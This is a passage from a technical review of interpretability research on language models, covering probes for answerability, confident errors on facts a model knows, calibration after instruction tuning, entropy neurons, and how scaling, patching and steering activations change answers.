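Unanswerable questions show another mismatch between a model's activations and its answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe separated 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The signal was slightly stronger on average for the unanswerable questions that the model answered than for those it declined, which suggests that a weak signal doesn't explain the missing refusals. However, the probe may be detecting a difference in style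 instead of answerability, because the answerable questions came from existing trivia and question-answering benchmarks and the unanswerable ones were written specially.

A readable signal can also have a large effect on behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions of which only a few are active at once. They found a "known" direction in Gemma 2 2B that was active mainly on names the model could recall facts about, and an "unknown" direction that was active mainly on names it couldn't. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it from the weights made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the "known" direction on a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, the model gave his birth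 date as August 1, 1994.

This signal affects whether the model answers, but it doesn't contain the answer. A researcher who reads "known" from the activations learns that the model can probably recall something about a person, but doesn't learn specific facts such as the person's birth date.

### Does the model have what the probe finds?

Alternatively, a probe with enough training examples could learn the task itself from traces of the input that survive in the activations. A control task checks for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which the model cannot have represented. Researchers call the difference between the real and control accuracy selectivity. Ding and Zhang's probes had a selectivity of 0.302 to 0.361, which puts the control accuracy at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The activations therefore explain most of the accuracy above chance, but perhaps not all of it.

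Another check is to train classifiers that don't use the output of the model's layers. Gekhman and colleagues trained one on word statistics and another on averaged input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Both scored about 50% on new questions, which is chance, while the probe on hidden states scored 64.0% (and 99.9% on its training data). The layers therefore made a real but modest contribution to the probe's accuracy on new questions.

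A model's visible text sometimes predicts whether its answer will be right better than its hidden states do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning, before any answer appeared, to predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. This did not beat every method that used the visible text.

A probe can also pick up a correlated feature. In the addition table above, every right sum has an even tens digit and every wrong sum has an odd one. The same is true of the two test sums. A probe that read only that digit would get a perfect score without any information about addition.

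*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured this problem with restaurant reviews. Klein trained probes to detect whether a review praised the service, on data where opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then compared reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, among probes with equivalent accuracy, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether it had this problem. Training on data where the two opinions were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect.

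A test in a new domain can expose the problem even when nobody knows which feature to balance. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes to detect impossible statistics in sources, such as a confidence interval that can't be right. Within one subject area, a probe in OLMo 3.1 reached an AUC of 0.995. When probes trained on one subject area were tested on another while models wrote a synthesis of sources, the AUC was 0.52 to 0.56, barely above chance. Probes for poor methodology did transfer, so the test could detect a general signal where one existed. The near-perfect score reflected something specific to the subject area. A comparable test of the addition probe would use different kinds of error, such as answers that are 7 too high.

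Finally, the information may be real but unused by any later layer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. To test for use, a researcher can remove the direction during a run. If $v$ is the direction scaled to length one, the edited activations are

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

If removing a direction from the model's activations doesn't change its answers, the model either didn't depend on that direction or had the same information elsewhere. Removing a random direction shows how much damage any such edit would do.

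Ding and Zhang tried this in Qwen2.5-7B on 30 pairs of commonsense questions, each pair differing only in which event was the cause and which the effect. Removing their direction cut the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they built the direction from differences between paired activations at the same layer, near the end of the network, so removing it was bound to make the pairs more alike. Pushing the activations along the direction changed accuracy on the counterintuitive questions by at most 2.5 points. The probe's direction does not seem to control the answer by itself.

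The same method can give different results in different models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as a concept's parent category could be read in four models. Editing the corresponding directions changed word predictions fairly well in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models keep a small, privileged set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. A probe might read information that never enters that set, which is one possible reason for the difference.

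A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent from the model. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose correctly between two actions, but the probe for the relation behind the choice did no better than the baselines. The information may have been in a form that this probe couldn't read.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidate answers by how likely a model was to write them and by the model's judgments when asked to assess them. The judgments gave the better ranking for every model and kind of question. This may be because a candidate answer gives the model another cue for recalling the fact. "Volvo Buses" can bring up what the model has stored about that company, while the question alone provides the cue "B58", which is also associated with BMW. Calderon and colleagues' results on reverse questions fit this explanation,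 since models could pick the right band from a list when they couldn't name it.

A model that reliably recognises right answers can be used to produce them if someone can list the candidates. The sum of two three-digit numbers must lie between 200 and 1998, so a program could have the model check all 1,799 possibilities. Nobody could do this to find a person's spouse, because there are about 8.2 billion people to check. Sampling answers from the model gives a shorter list, but this helps only if that list includes the right answer. For the 9% of questions where the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never wrote it, someone had to supply the answer.

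Those cases are therefore evidence that the models could recognise the answer, but much weaker evidence that they could produce it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage may have concentrated probability on one answer and made other previously plausible answers very unlikely. If so, the model from before that later training should write some of the missing answers when sampled, which would show that it could once produce them from the question.

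## Do these failures happen mainly when the model is uncertain?

Some of these failures could happen when the model is uncertain. If GPT-2's addition procedure is only weakly active, the logit of 1140 could end up just below that of 1130, and the model would split its probability almost evenly between the two. If most failures on solvable tasks arise this way, the model should have low confidence when it fails on them, and its confident errors should mostly concern things it doesn't know.

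Weak activation doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain when it fails, because its confidence also depends on how strongly it is pushed towards the wrong answer. If the push towards the correct answer, 1140, is weak, the result is a near tie when the push towards 1130 is also weak, and a confident error when the push towards 1130 is strong. Confident errors on solvable tasks would therefore not rule out weak activation, but they would make low confidence a poor sign of it.

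### Errors on facts the model knows

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model reliably gets right and then tried to make it fail on them. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three open-weight base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of short-answer factual questions.

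Simhi and colleagues had each model answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, using a prompt with three worked examples. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between. About two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers counted as known. Labels produced with different temperatures, sample counts and worked examples agreed on 92% to 94% of questions on average, although agreement fell to about 80% when the prompt had no worked examples.

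Simhi and colleagues then repeated the questions about known facts with different prompt openings. Some were requests for accuracy, some were written as if by a particular kind of person seeking help, and some resembled ordinary chatbot requests. The least innocuous one described a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test, and it contained deliberate typos.

For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear when asked for the national animal of Greenland. But when the prompt began with "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

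The models got 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA facts and 7% to 14% of known Natural Questions facts wrong, depending on the model and opening. The change of prompt must have caused the Greenland error, because both answers came from greedy decoding, which has no random sampling. However, the new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the added sentence may not be the only cause.

The scoring rule required an exact match within five tokens, which may also have inflated these rates. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 of the errors by hand and found that only one was a correct answer. But for their study of certainty, they later filtered out synonyms, near-matches and non-answers, which removed 10% to 45% of the errors. They describe that filter as very harsh, so it surely removed some real errors too.

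The failures don't seem to come from a common set of tricky questions. On facts that two models both knew, the similarity between their sets of errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 0 means no shared errors and 1 means identical sets. Even within one model, different kinds of opening produced sets of errors with a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.47.

The six-answer method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which found errors on 4% to 24% of known facts. Error rates were highest when prompts contained false examples, such as giving helium as the element with the symbol H. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts.

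That difference supports the labels, but it doesn't show that asking for accuracy helps. Almost the same instruction had caused some of the errors. If a model usually gets a fact right, and a question was picked because the model failed it under one prompt, the model will often answer it correctly under any other prompt.

### How confident the errors are

Knowledge and certainty combine in four ways, and Simhi and colleagues give each a name in *HACK*:

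| | Wrong with high certainty | Wrong with low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact known** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Fact unknown** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

If failures on solvable tasks come from near ties, the errors on known facts should nearly all be hesitation.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. The first was the probability of the answer's first token, skipping filler such as "The answer is". The second was the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely token. For the third, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the model spread its probability over the groups. If ten samples all give the answer "Arctic fox" in different words, semantic entropy is low, which means certainty is high.

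To split certain from uncertain answers, they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes when it treats every certain answer as right and every uncertain one as wrong:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big( \#\{\text{wrong, certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right, certainty} < t\} \big)$$

Suppose four wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and four right ones have 0.25, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies two answers, the wrong one at 0.8 and the right one at 0.25, and no threshold does better. One of the four errors therefore counts as certain. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because right answers are far more common. With the natural proportions, the threshold would have been lower to keep more right answers above it, and more errors would have counted as certain.

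Across the three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were made with certainty. These percentages are shares of the errors, so a model that gets 10% of known facts wrong, for example, and makes 30% of those errors with certainty, is confidently wrong about 3% of known facts.

The share of errors that count as certain depends heavily on how certainty is measured. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, 42.1% of the errors were certain by the gap between the top two tokens, but only 20.0% were by semantic entropy. Some answers counted as certain also had only moderate confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), which first reported such errors, used a probability threshold of about 0.5 for base Mistral in one test, and about 20% of the model's errors were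 above it. But in the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B made errors with about the same certainty as the 9B version.

Confident errors also recurred across different openings more than chance would predict. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under different openings had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random sets of errors of the same size. A question that produces a confident wrong answer under one opening is therefore fairly likely to do so under another.

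In most failures on known facts, the model is less certain than it usually is when it answers correctly, which fits the near-tie account. But a sizeable minority of failures don't follow this pattern, and existing safeguards handle them badly. Simhi and colleagues tested error-detection methods by measuring the share of high-certainty errors each one caught. Prompting a model to reflect on its answer did worst. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general but much worse on these, as expected, since these errors were selected for high certainty.

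A probe on the model's activations, trained on a set of examples enriched with errors the model made with high certainty, beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points. The activations in the failed run therefore contain some sign of the error that is absent from the output probabilities, although the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies such errors.

### A looser definition of solvable

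These failures are only a small part of a model's errors if knowing an answer means getting it right six times out of six, which is a strict standard. Llama, when instructed to be truthful on TriviaQA, knew 66% of the questions by this standard and failed in this way on about 5.3% of those, or 3.5% of all questions. It gave no right answer to another 30.6% of all questions.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used a much looser standard. They counted an error as correctable if any reworded question, changed instruction or different sampling setting produced the right answer, with no hints added. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% to 64% of wrong answers were correctable. For the median correctable error, only 17% of the rewordings worked for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

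If correctable errors came mostly from indecision, error detectors based on uncertainty should find them easily. Kim and colleagues tested seven such detectors. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspect, correctable errors averaged 0.43 and errors that no rewording fixed averaged 0.54. The detectors missed about 36% of the correctable errors and 34% of the others. These results give no sign that correctable errors are easier to spot, and only weak evidence that they are harder, because the scores varied widely between detectors.

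Kim and colleagues also let the models say "I don't know". The share of wrong answers that the models never corrected and never expressed doubt about fell from 36% to 4%, while the correctable share barely changed. The labels largely guarantee this result, because a question that the model answers correctly in one wording counts as correctable even if the model says "I don't know" to every other wording. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models admit when they don't know an answer but not when they are unsure of it.

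### Confidence after further training

The higher confidence of instruction-tuned Mistral fits a broader pattern. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with high confidence, defined as an average token probability of at least 0.95. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

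The chat format explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Mistral the same plain prompts as the base model, it still made 864 of these errors, compared with 63 for the base model. Sampling again often didn't help, because instruction-tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of their confident errors. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, barely better than chance, in instruction-tuned models.

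Many of these confident errors are probably on questions the model can't solve. In over 35% of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined in Mistral, the right answer's token ranked below 50th, and probes on the middle layers didn't find the right answer either. The study shows that further training makes confidence a worse guide to errors of every kind, including those due to missing knowledge.

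Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably reveal its errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones but often still high. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged about 99% in a language model that runs on users' own devices, and that comparing five sampled answers detected errors better than any signal from a single answer.

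### Early commitment and lasting doubt

A model's confidence has little room to change during a short factual answer, but in a long calculation it may start low and end high. For example, if the model fails to carry the 1 from the ones column of 847 + 293, it can add the remaining columns with near certainty and still get 1130 instead of 1140. A tester who checks confidence only on the last line will miss any uncertainty in the earlier steps.

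Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, studied when signs of failure appear in written reasoning. They tested models from the two-billion-weight Qwen3.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro on school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. At each token they computed five signals:

- the entropy
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the negative log probability of the top token
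- the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability
- the share of leading candidates with at least 90% of the top token's probability

Thoria and colleagues gave a classifier the average and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and had it predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They compared each result with that of a classifier that used the whole text. In a committed failure, the opening tokens predict failure better than the whole text does, which they interpret as the model settling on a wrong path early. In persistent uncertainty, doubt continues to the end, and the whole text predicts failure best.

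Gemma4-31B on programming problems is one of the clearest cases of commitment. The area under the precision–recall curve, which equals the failure rate for random guessing, was 0.43 for the first 256 tokens and 0.37 for the full text. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern on competition mathematics, where the area was about 0.06 lower for the first 128 tokens than for the full text.

Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as showing commitment and 9 as showing persistent uncertainty. GPT-OSS-20B showed persistent uncertainty on the same school mathematics problems where Llama and the smallest Qwen showed commitment, so the task alone doesn't determine the pattern.

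However, the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is modest. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, but 14 of those successes are nearly automatic, because a combination counts as committed only if an early window beats the full text. Picking the best of several windows also makes a combination more likely to count as committed, since one window may beat the full text by chance. Most of the committed cases were weak, with confidence intervals that included zero, and the early window's average advantage was only 0.013.

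The labels also describe a model's failures on a whole test, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular failure was committed. Thoria and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve the failed problems on another attempt. But their results do suggest that it matters when a tester measures uncertainty.

On the graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 complete attempts predicted failure far better (a score of about 0.78) than the token signals from one attempt (about 0.42). But agreement can't reveal an error that a model repeats every time, as happened with most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled.

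### Why a low probability is hard to interpret

A model can give an answer a low probability just because there are several good ways to write it. Suppose the correct answer is 1140, and the model gives "1140", "1,140" and "The sum is 1140" a probability of 0.3 each and "1130" the remaining 0.1. The entropy over the written answers is high, at 1.31 nats, even though the model will be right 90% of the time. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

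The question may also be ambiguous. A model asked who won the World Cup could reasonably spread its probability over several countries if it doesn't know which year or sport the user means. A model that lacks the fact may spread its probability in much the same way. Low confidence could reflect weak activation only when the right answer and a wrong one are close in probability.

Some neurons can also change confidence without changing the answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Before a model computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. What Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer, have large output vectors that point in directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. When they increase the size of the stream, the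 normalisation step divides everything by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. If the size grows by a factor $k$, the decision margin changes roughly like this:

$$m' \approx \frac{m}{k}$$

This has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by $k$. The invented model that confidently answers 1130 assigns probabilities of 0.97 to 1130, 0.02 to 1140 and 0.01 to another wrong answer. With $k = 2$, these become about 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.63 nats and the margin shrinks from −3.88 to −1.94, but the model still answers 1130. It looks less certain, although the evidence for 1140 has not improved relative to the evidence for 1130.

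Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Small by fixing individual neurons at their average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this while holding the normalisation scale constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B.

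They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common it is. When a model is unsure, these neurons can push its predictions towards common words. Because they affect some tokens more than others, they can in principle change which answer comes first.

Later work mostly supports the account of entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that fixing three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values lowered entropy by over 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. But entropy neurons can affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gave models text that contradicted their stored knowledge. Disabling entropy neurons was more likely than disabling random neurons to change whether the models relied on the text or on their stored knowledge.

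Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why further training makes models more confident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their further-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties.

Even when low confidence indicates an error, it does little to distinguish a latent capability from a missing one. The Llama figures imply about 35 errors on known facts and 306 on unknown facts per 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If low confidence flagged 80% of the errors in each group, it would flag 28 on known facts and 245 on unknown ones, so only about one in ten flagged errors would involve a fact the model knows. It would also miss the seven confident errors on known facts.

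The decision margin is more informative because it measures how far the right answer was behind in the failed run. But a large negative margin doesn't show that the ability is missing, since Llama can be confidently wrong about a fact that it gets right six times out of six with another prompt.

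## How does changing internal units change an answer?

If the correct token scores only slightly lower than the token the model chooses, increasing the activations of neurons that support the correct token should make it score higher. The increase needed depends on the gap between the two scores, called the decision margin, and on how differently each neuron affects the two tokens.

### Amplifying one neuron

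A feed-forward layer adds $\sum_i a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its fixed output vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) found that individual terms in this sum often correspond to recognisable concepts, while the layer's whole output is hard to interpret, so it makes sense to look at the terms one at a time.

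Amplification multiplies $a_i$ by a factor $s$. The neuron then adds $s\,a_i v_i$ to the stream instead of $a_i v_i$, so the stream changes by $(s-1)\,a_i v_i$.

To turn the final stream $h$ into logits, the model divides it by $\sigma$, a measure of its size, and takes the dot product with a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$:

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h}{\sigma}$$

(This leaves out a constant and folds the other fixed steps of the normalisation into $u_t$.) Suppose that amplification doesn't change $\sigma$ and that no later layer reacts to it. If $c$ is the correct token, $r$ is its strongest rival and the temperature is 1, the decision margin $m$ changes by

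$$\Delta m \approx \frac{(s-1)\,a_i\,v_i\cdot(u_c-u_r)}{\sigma}$$

The dot product is positive when the neuron's output vector points more towards the correct token than towards the rival.

For example, let $a_i = 2$, $v_i\cdot(u_c-u_r) = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 4$. Doubling the activation then shifts the margin by 0.4. If the margin was −0.3, it becomes +0.1, and greedy decoding switches from 1130 to 1140. If the margin was −3, it becomes −2.6, and the model still answers 1130. To reverse that margin with this neuron alone, a researcher would have to multiply its activation by more than 8.5, well above the factors of 1.5 to 3 that Akhtar and colleagues describe. Doubling the activations of ten such neurons could also reverse it, because together they would shift the margin by 4.

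In both cases, the odds of 1140 against 1130 rise by 49%, because $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$. With the margin at −3, 1140 goes from 5% as likely as 1130 to 7% as likely. A large percentage gain in the right answer's probability can therefore leave the model's answer unchanged.

Amplification multiplies an activation, so it has no effect when the activation is zero. It can help an addition procedure outweigh other influences on the answer only if the wording of the question has already triggered that procedure.

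Amplifying a neuron lowers the margin when the neuron contributes more to the rival than to the correct answer. If the dot product in the example were −0.8, doubling the activation would take the margin from −0.3 to −0.7, and switching the neuron off would take it to +0.1. Activations can also be negative, so whether amplification helps depends on the sign of the whole product $a_i\,v_i\cdot(u_c-u_r)$.

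The formula assumes that the researcher scales individual neurons. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) does this by multiplying chosen activations just before the layer combines them with their output vectors. But Akhtar and colleagues say they intervene at the feed-forward output. Taken literally, that would mean scaling coordinates of the summed output, where the contributions of all 4,096 neurons are mixed.

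### What each operation brings in from outside

Scaling is one of several ways to change a model's activations. They differ in how much information about the answer they could bring into the run. This table goes roughly from least to most:

| Operation | Formula | What comes from outside the run |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | $a_i' = 0$ | The choice of units |
| Scaling | $a_i' = s\,a_i$ | The choice of units and a factor |
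| Setting to a reference value | $a_i' = k_i$ | One number per unit, usually from other texts |
| Patching | $a_i' = a_i^{\text{source}}$ | The units' values in another run, which may have involved the answer |
| Adding a direction | $h' = h + \beta d$ | A number for every coordinate of the stream, often thousands |

The order of the last two can change. A direction $d$ averaged over hundreds of different sums contains little information about any particular sum, while a patch from a run whose prompt contained "= 1140" could supply the answer.

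*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that amplification can't induce a feature that isn't already present, because it only scales what is there. Akhtar and colleagues go further, saying that no new information enters the model. That is nearly right for a setting fixed in advance, but choosing the setting can add information. They tried 2,016 combinations of layer, number of neurons and factor for each task. Picking one of 2,016 options can convey about 11 bits, which is enough to specify any whole number from 1000 to 1999 (about 10 bits). In principle, a tester who knew the answer could search for a setting that happened to produce it. Choosing a setting on some sums and then testing it on new ones avoids this problem.

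Scaling factors can also be trained to push an answer either way. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained factors to change a model's choice between a right and a wrong token. One prompt contained the false statement that the capital of Germany is Paris, followed by a question about the capital. They trained the same factors to favour "Berlin" when applied with a positive sign and "Paris" when applied with a negative one. Scaling still gives far less freedom to change activations than adding vectors does. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling the residual stream once per layer and position takes 912 trained numbers, while adding a trained vector at each of the same places takes 1,459,200.

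**Reference values.** *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) turned some concepts up by setting chosen units to the 99th percentile of their responses across a dataset, and turned others down by setting units to the 1st percentile. Unlike scaling, this works on a unit whose activation is zero, but it replaces the unit's response to the current question with a value from other texts.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed a model's answers by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, Qwen3-1.7B answers "Scar". Yavuz recorded the model's activations on an easier question, who the main character is, and copied the values of 12 neurons into the original run. The model then answered "Simba". It switched to the easier question's answer in 9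 of 11 such pairs, and never when Yavuz patched 12 random neurons.

Part of that effect came from disruption alone. Patching in activations from the matching question typically removed 152% of the right answer's lead, enough to reverse it, but patching the same neurons from an unrelated question still removed 85%.

**Adding a direction.** Early steering work shows how much information a trained vector can carry. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) trained a vector for each target sentence so that adding it to a frozen model's activations would make the model write that sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when researchers tried it on an older kind of network.

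Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a single vector can hold. They trained one vector per text and placed it at the start of the input to Llama-3.1-8B. The frozen model could then reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book, or 792 tokens of random words, almost perfectly. A vector with that capacity could easily hold a short answer such as "1140", though these vectors were part of the input rather than directions added partway through the model.

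A trained direction can also give a model a general skill. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that adding one fixed, trained vector at a lower or middle layer recovered most of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

Directions can also change an answer because they are very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model English–Spanish word pairs as examples, but shuffled the translations so that "dog" might go with "gato". They tried to restore the right translation of a new word. Copying the final token's activations from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer worked on all 64 prompts. Copying them at only one layer had almost no effect.

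Adding a steering vector at that one layer produced 82% of the gain from the full patch, but the vector was 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two runs. When Shih and colleagues shrank it to natural size, it had almost no effect. A Qwen model converting verbs to the past tense showed the same pattern, with a vector 77 times the natural size. The added vector did not recreate the state the model normally reaches at that layer when it does the task.

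**Switching off.** Setting a unit to zero can do more than remove information, because zero may be an unusual value for that unit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models judging whether statements are true, and placed every intervention on a scale $\lambda$. A neuron's normal activation is at $\lambda = 1$, its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value is at $\lambda = -1$, and the midpoint is at 0. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero then puts it at $\lambda = -2$, which is further in the "false" direction than its activation on the false statement.

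### Why the formula is only a first estimate

The formula covers only the direct path from a neuron to the logits, but later layers also take as input what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, a neuron in an early layer might help represent the carry in 847 + 293. Its output vector needn't point towards "1140", so the formula could give a shift of zero. Amplifying the neuron could still correct the answer by changing what later layers compute.

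Shih and colleagues showed this indirect path in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B they had trained to follow a series of moves and write the current state after each one. They edited part of the state inside the model without changing the written text. The model computed the next state from the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after similar random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied an intermediate value rather than the final answer.

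Later layers can also counteract a change. In GPT-2 XL, some attention heads retrieve a name from earlier in the text and raise its logit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes later heads that respond to the retrieved name by lowering its logit. Strengthening the retrieval would probably make these later heads lower the logit more.

Ahmad and colleagues measured such opposition in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They weakened or reversed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most for the true-or-false verdict, and found that a later unit's contribution $E$ to the verdict followed a nearly straight line:

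$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and $\gamma$ measures how the unit responds to them. Of 81 later units, 52 had a negative $\gamma$, so they opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength. Another 16 reinforced it. The proportions might differ among other units, because Ahmad and colleagues selected these 81 for having output vectors related to words for truth or falsehood.

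The opposing units would plausibly cancel part of any amplification, but this is a guess that assumes the line continues above $\lambda = 1$. Ahmad and colleagues never made the signal stronger than normal, and the response levelled off when they pushed far in the other direction.

Normalisation causes a different error, because a larger activation can change $\sigma$. This narrows or widens the margin between the two tokens without changing which one scores higher. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied have the same effect.

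Holding $\sigma$ fixed can cause a large error in the estimated effect on a single token's logit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared such estimates with the true direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found an average error of about 49% of the effect's size. The error disappeared in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when researchers switch off an attention head, the change in $\sigma$ makes up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. In the true-or-false task, however, Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the later units' response to normalisation.

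Adding up the effects of separate neurons also only approximates their combined effect. In Yavuz's patching experiments, groups of neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted by summing their individual effects. The sum was more accurate in *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), which tested pairs of neurons in Qwen3-4B that each had a measurable effect. The combined effect differed from the sum by only 2% on average.

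### How researchers choose the units

GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons, so a researcher needs some way to decide which to change. Akhtar and colleagues gave the model task prompts, such as sums, and neutral descriptive sentences. They then ranked the neurons in each layer by the difference in mean activation:

$$D_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{task}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{neutral}}$$

This finds neurons that respond to the task, but a neuron can respond to a sum without helping to solve it. It might detect digits, or question marks, or text that looks like homework. Suppose that three neurons are inactive on neutral text and behave as follows on sums:

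| Neuron | Mean activation on sums | Effect on margin per unit of activation | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Ranking the units by response selects A and B. Doubling these two raises the margin from −0.3 to −0.2, so the answer is still wrong. Doubling B and C instead raises it to +0.6, which makes the answer correct.

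Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying a neuron's response by its effect on the logits. They measure the response by changing something relevant in the prompt, such as a digit in an arithmetic question. In one comparison, switching off 50 neurons chosen by response alone had less effect than switching off 10, because some of the 50 pushed in opposite directions. But their score relies on the direct path to the logits, so it could miss an early neuron that represents the carry.

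Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested selecting units by their response in models with 3 to 90 billion weights. They looked for units that were more active on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic, and set the top 1% to zero. This didn't hurt performance on mathematical benchmarks significantly more than zeroing random units. On one benchmark, MATH, zeroing the 1% with the lowest response did more damage than either. The choice of test may partly explain these results, since units involved in addition and subtraction might matter little for algebra or geometry problems.

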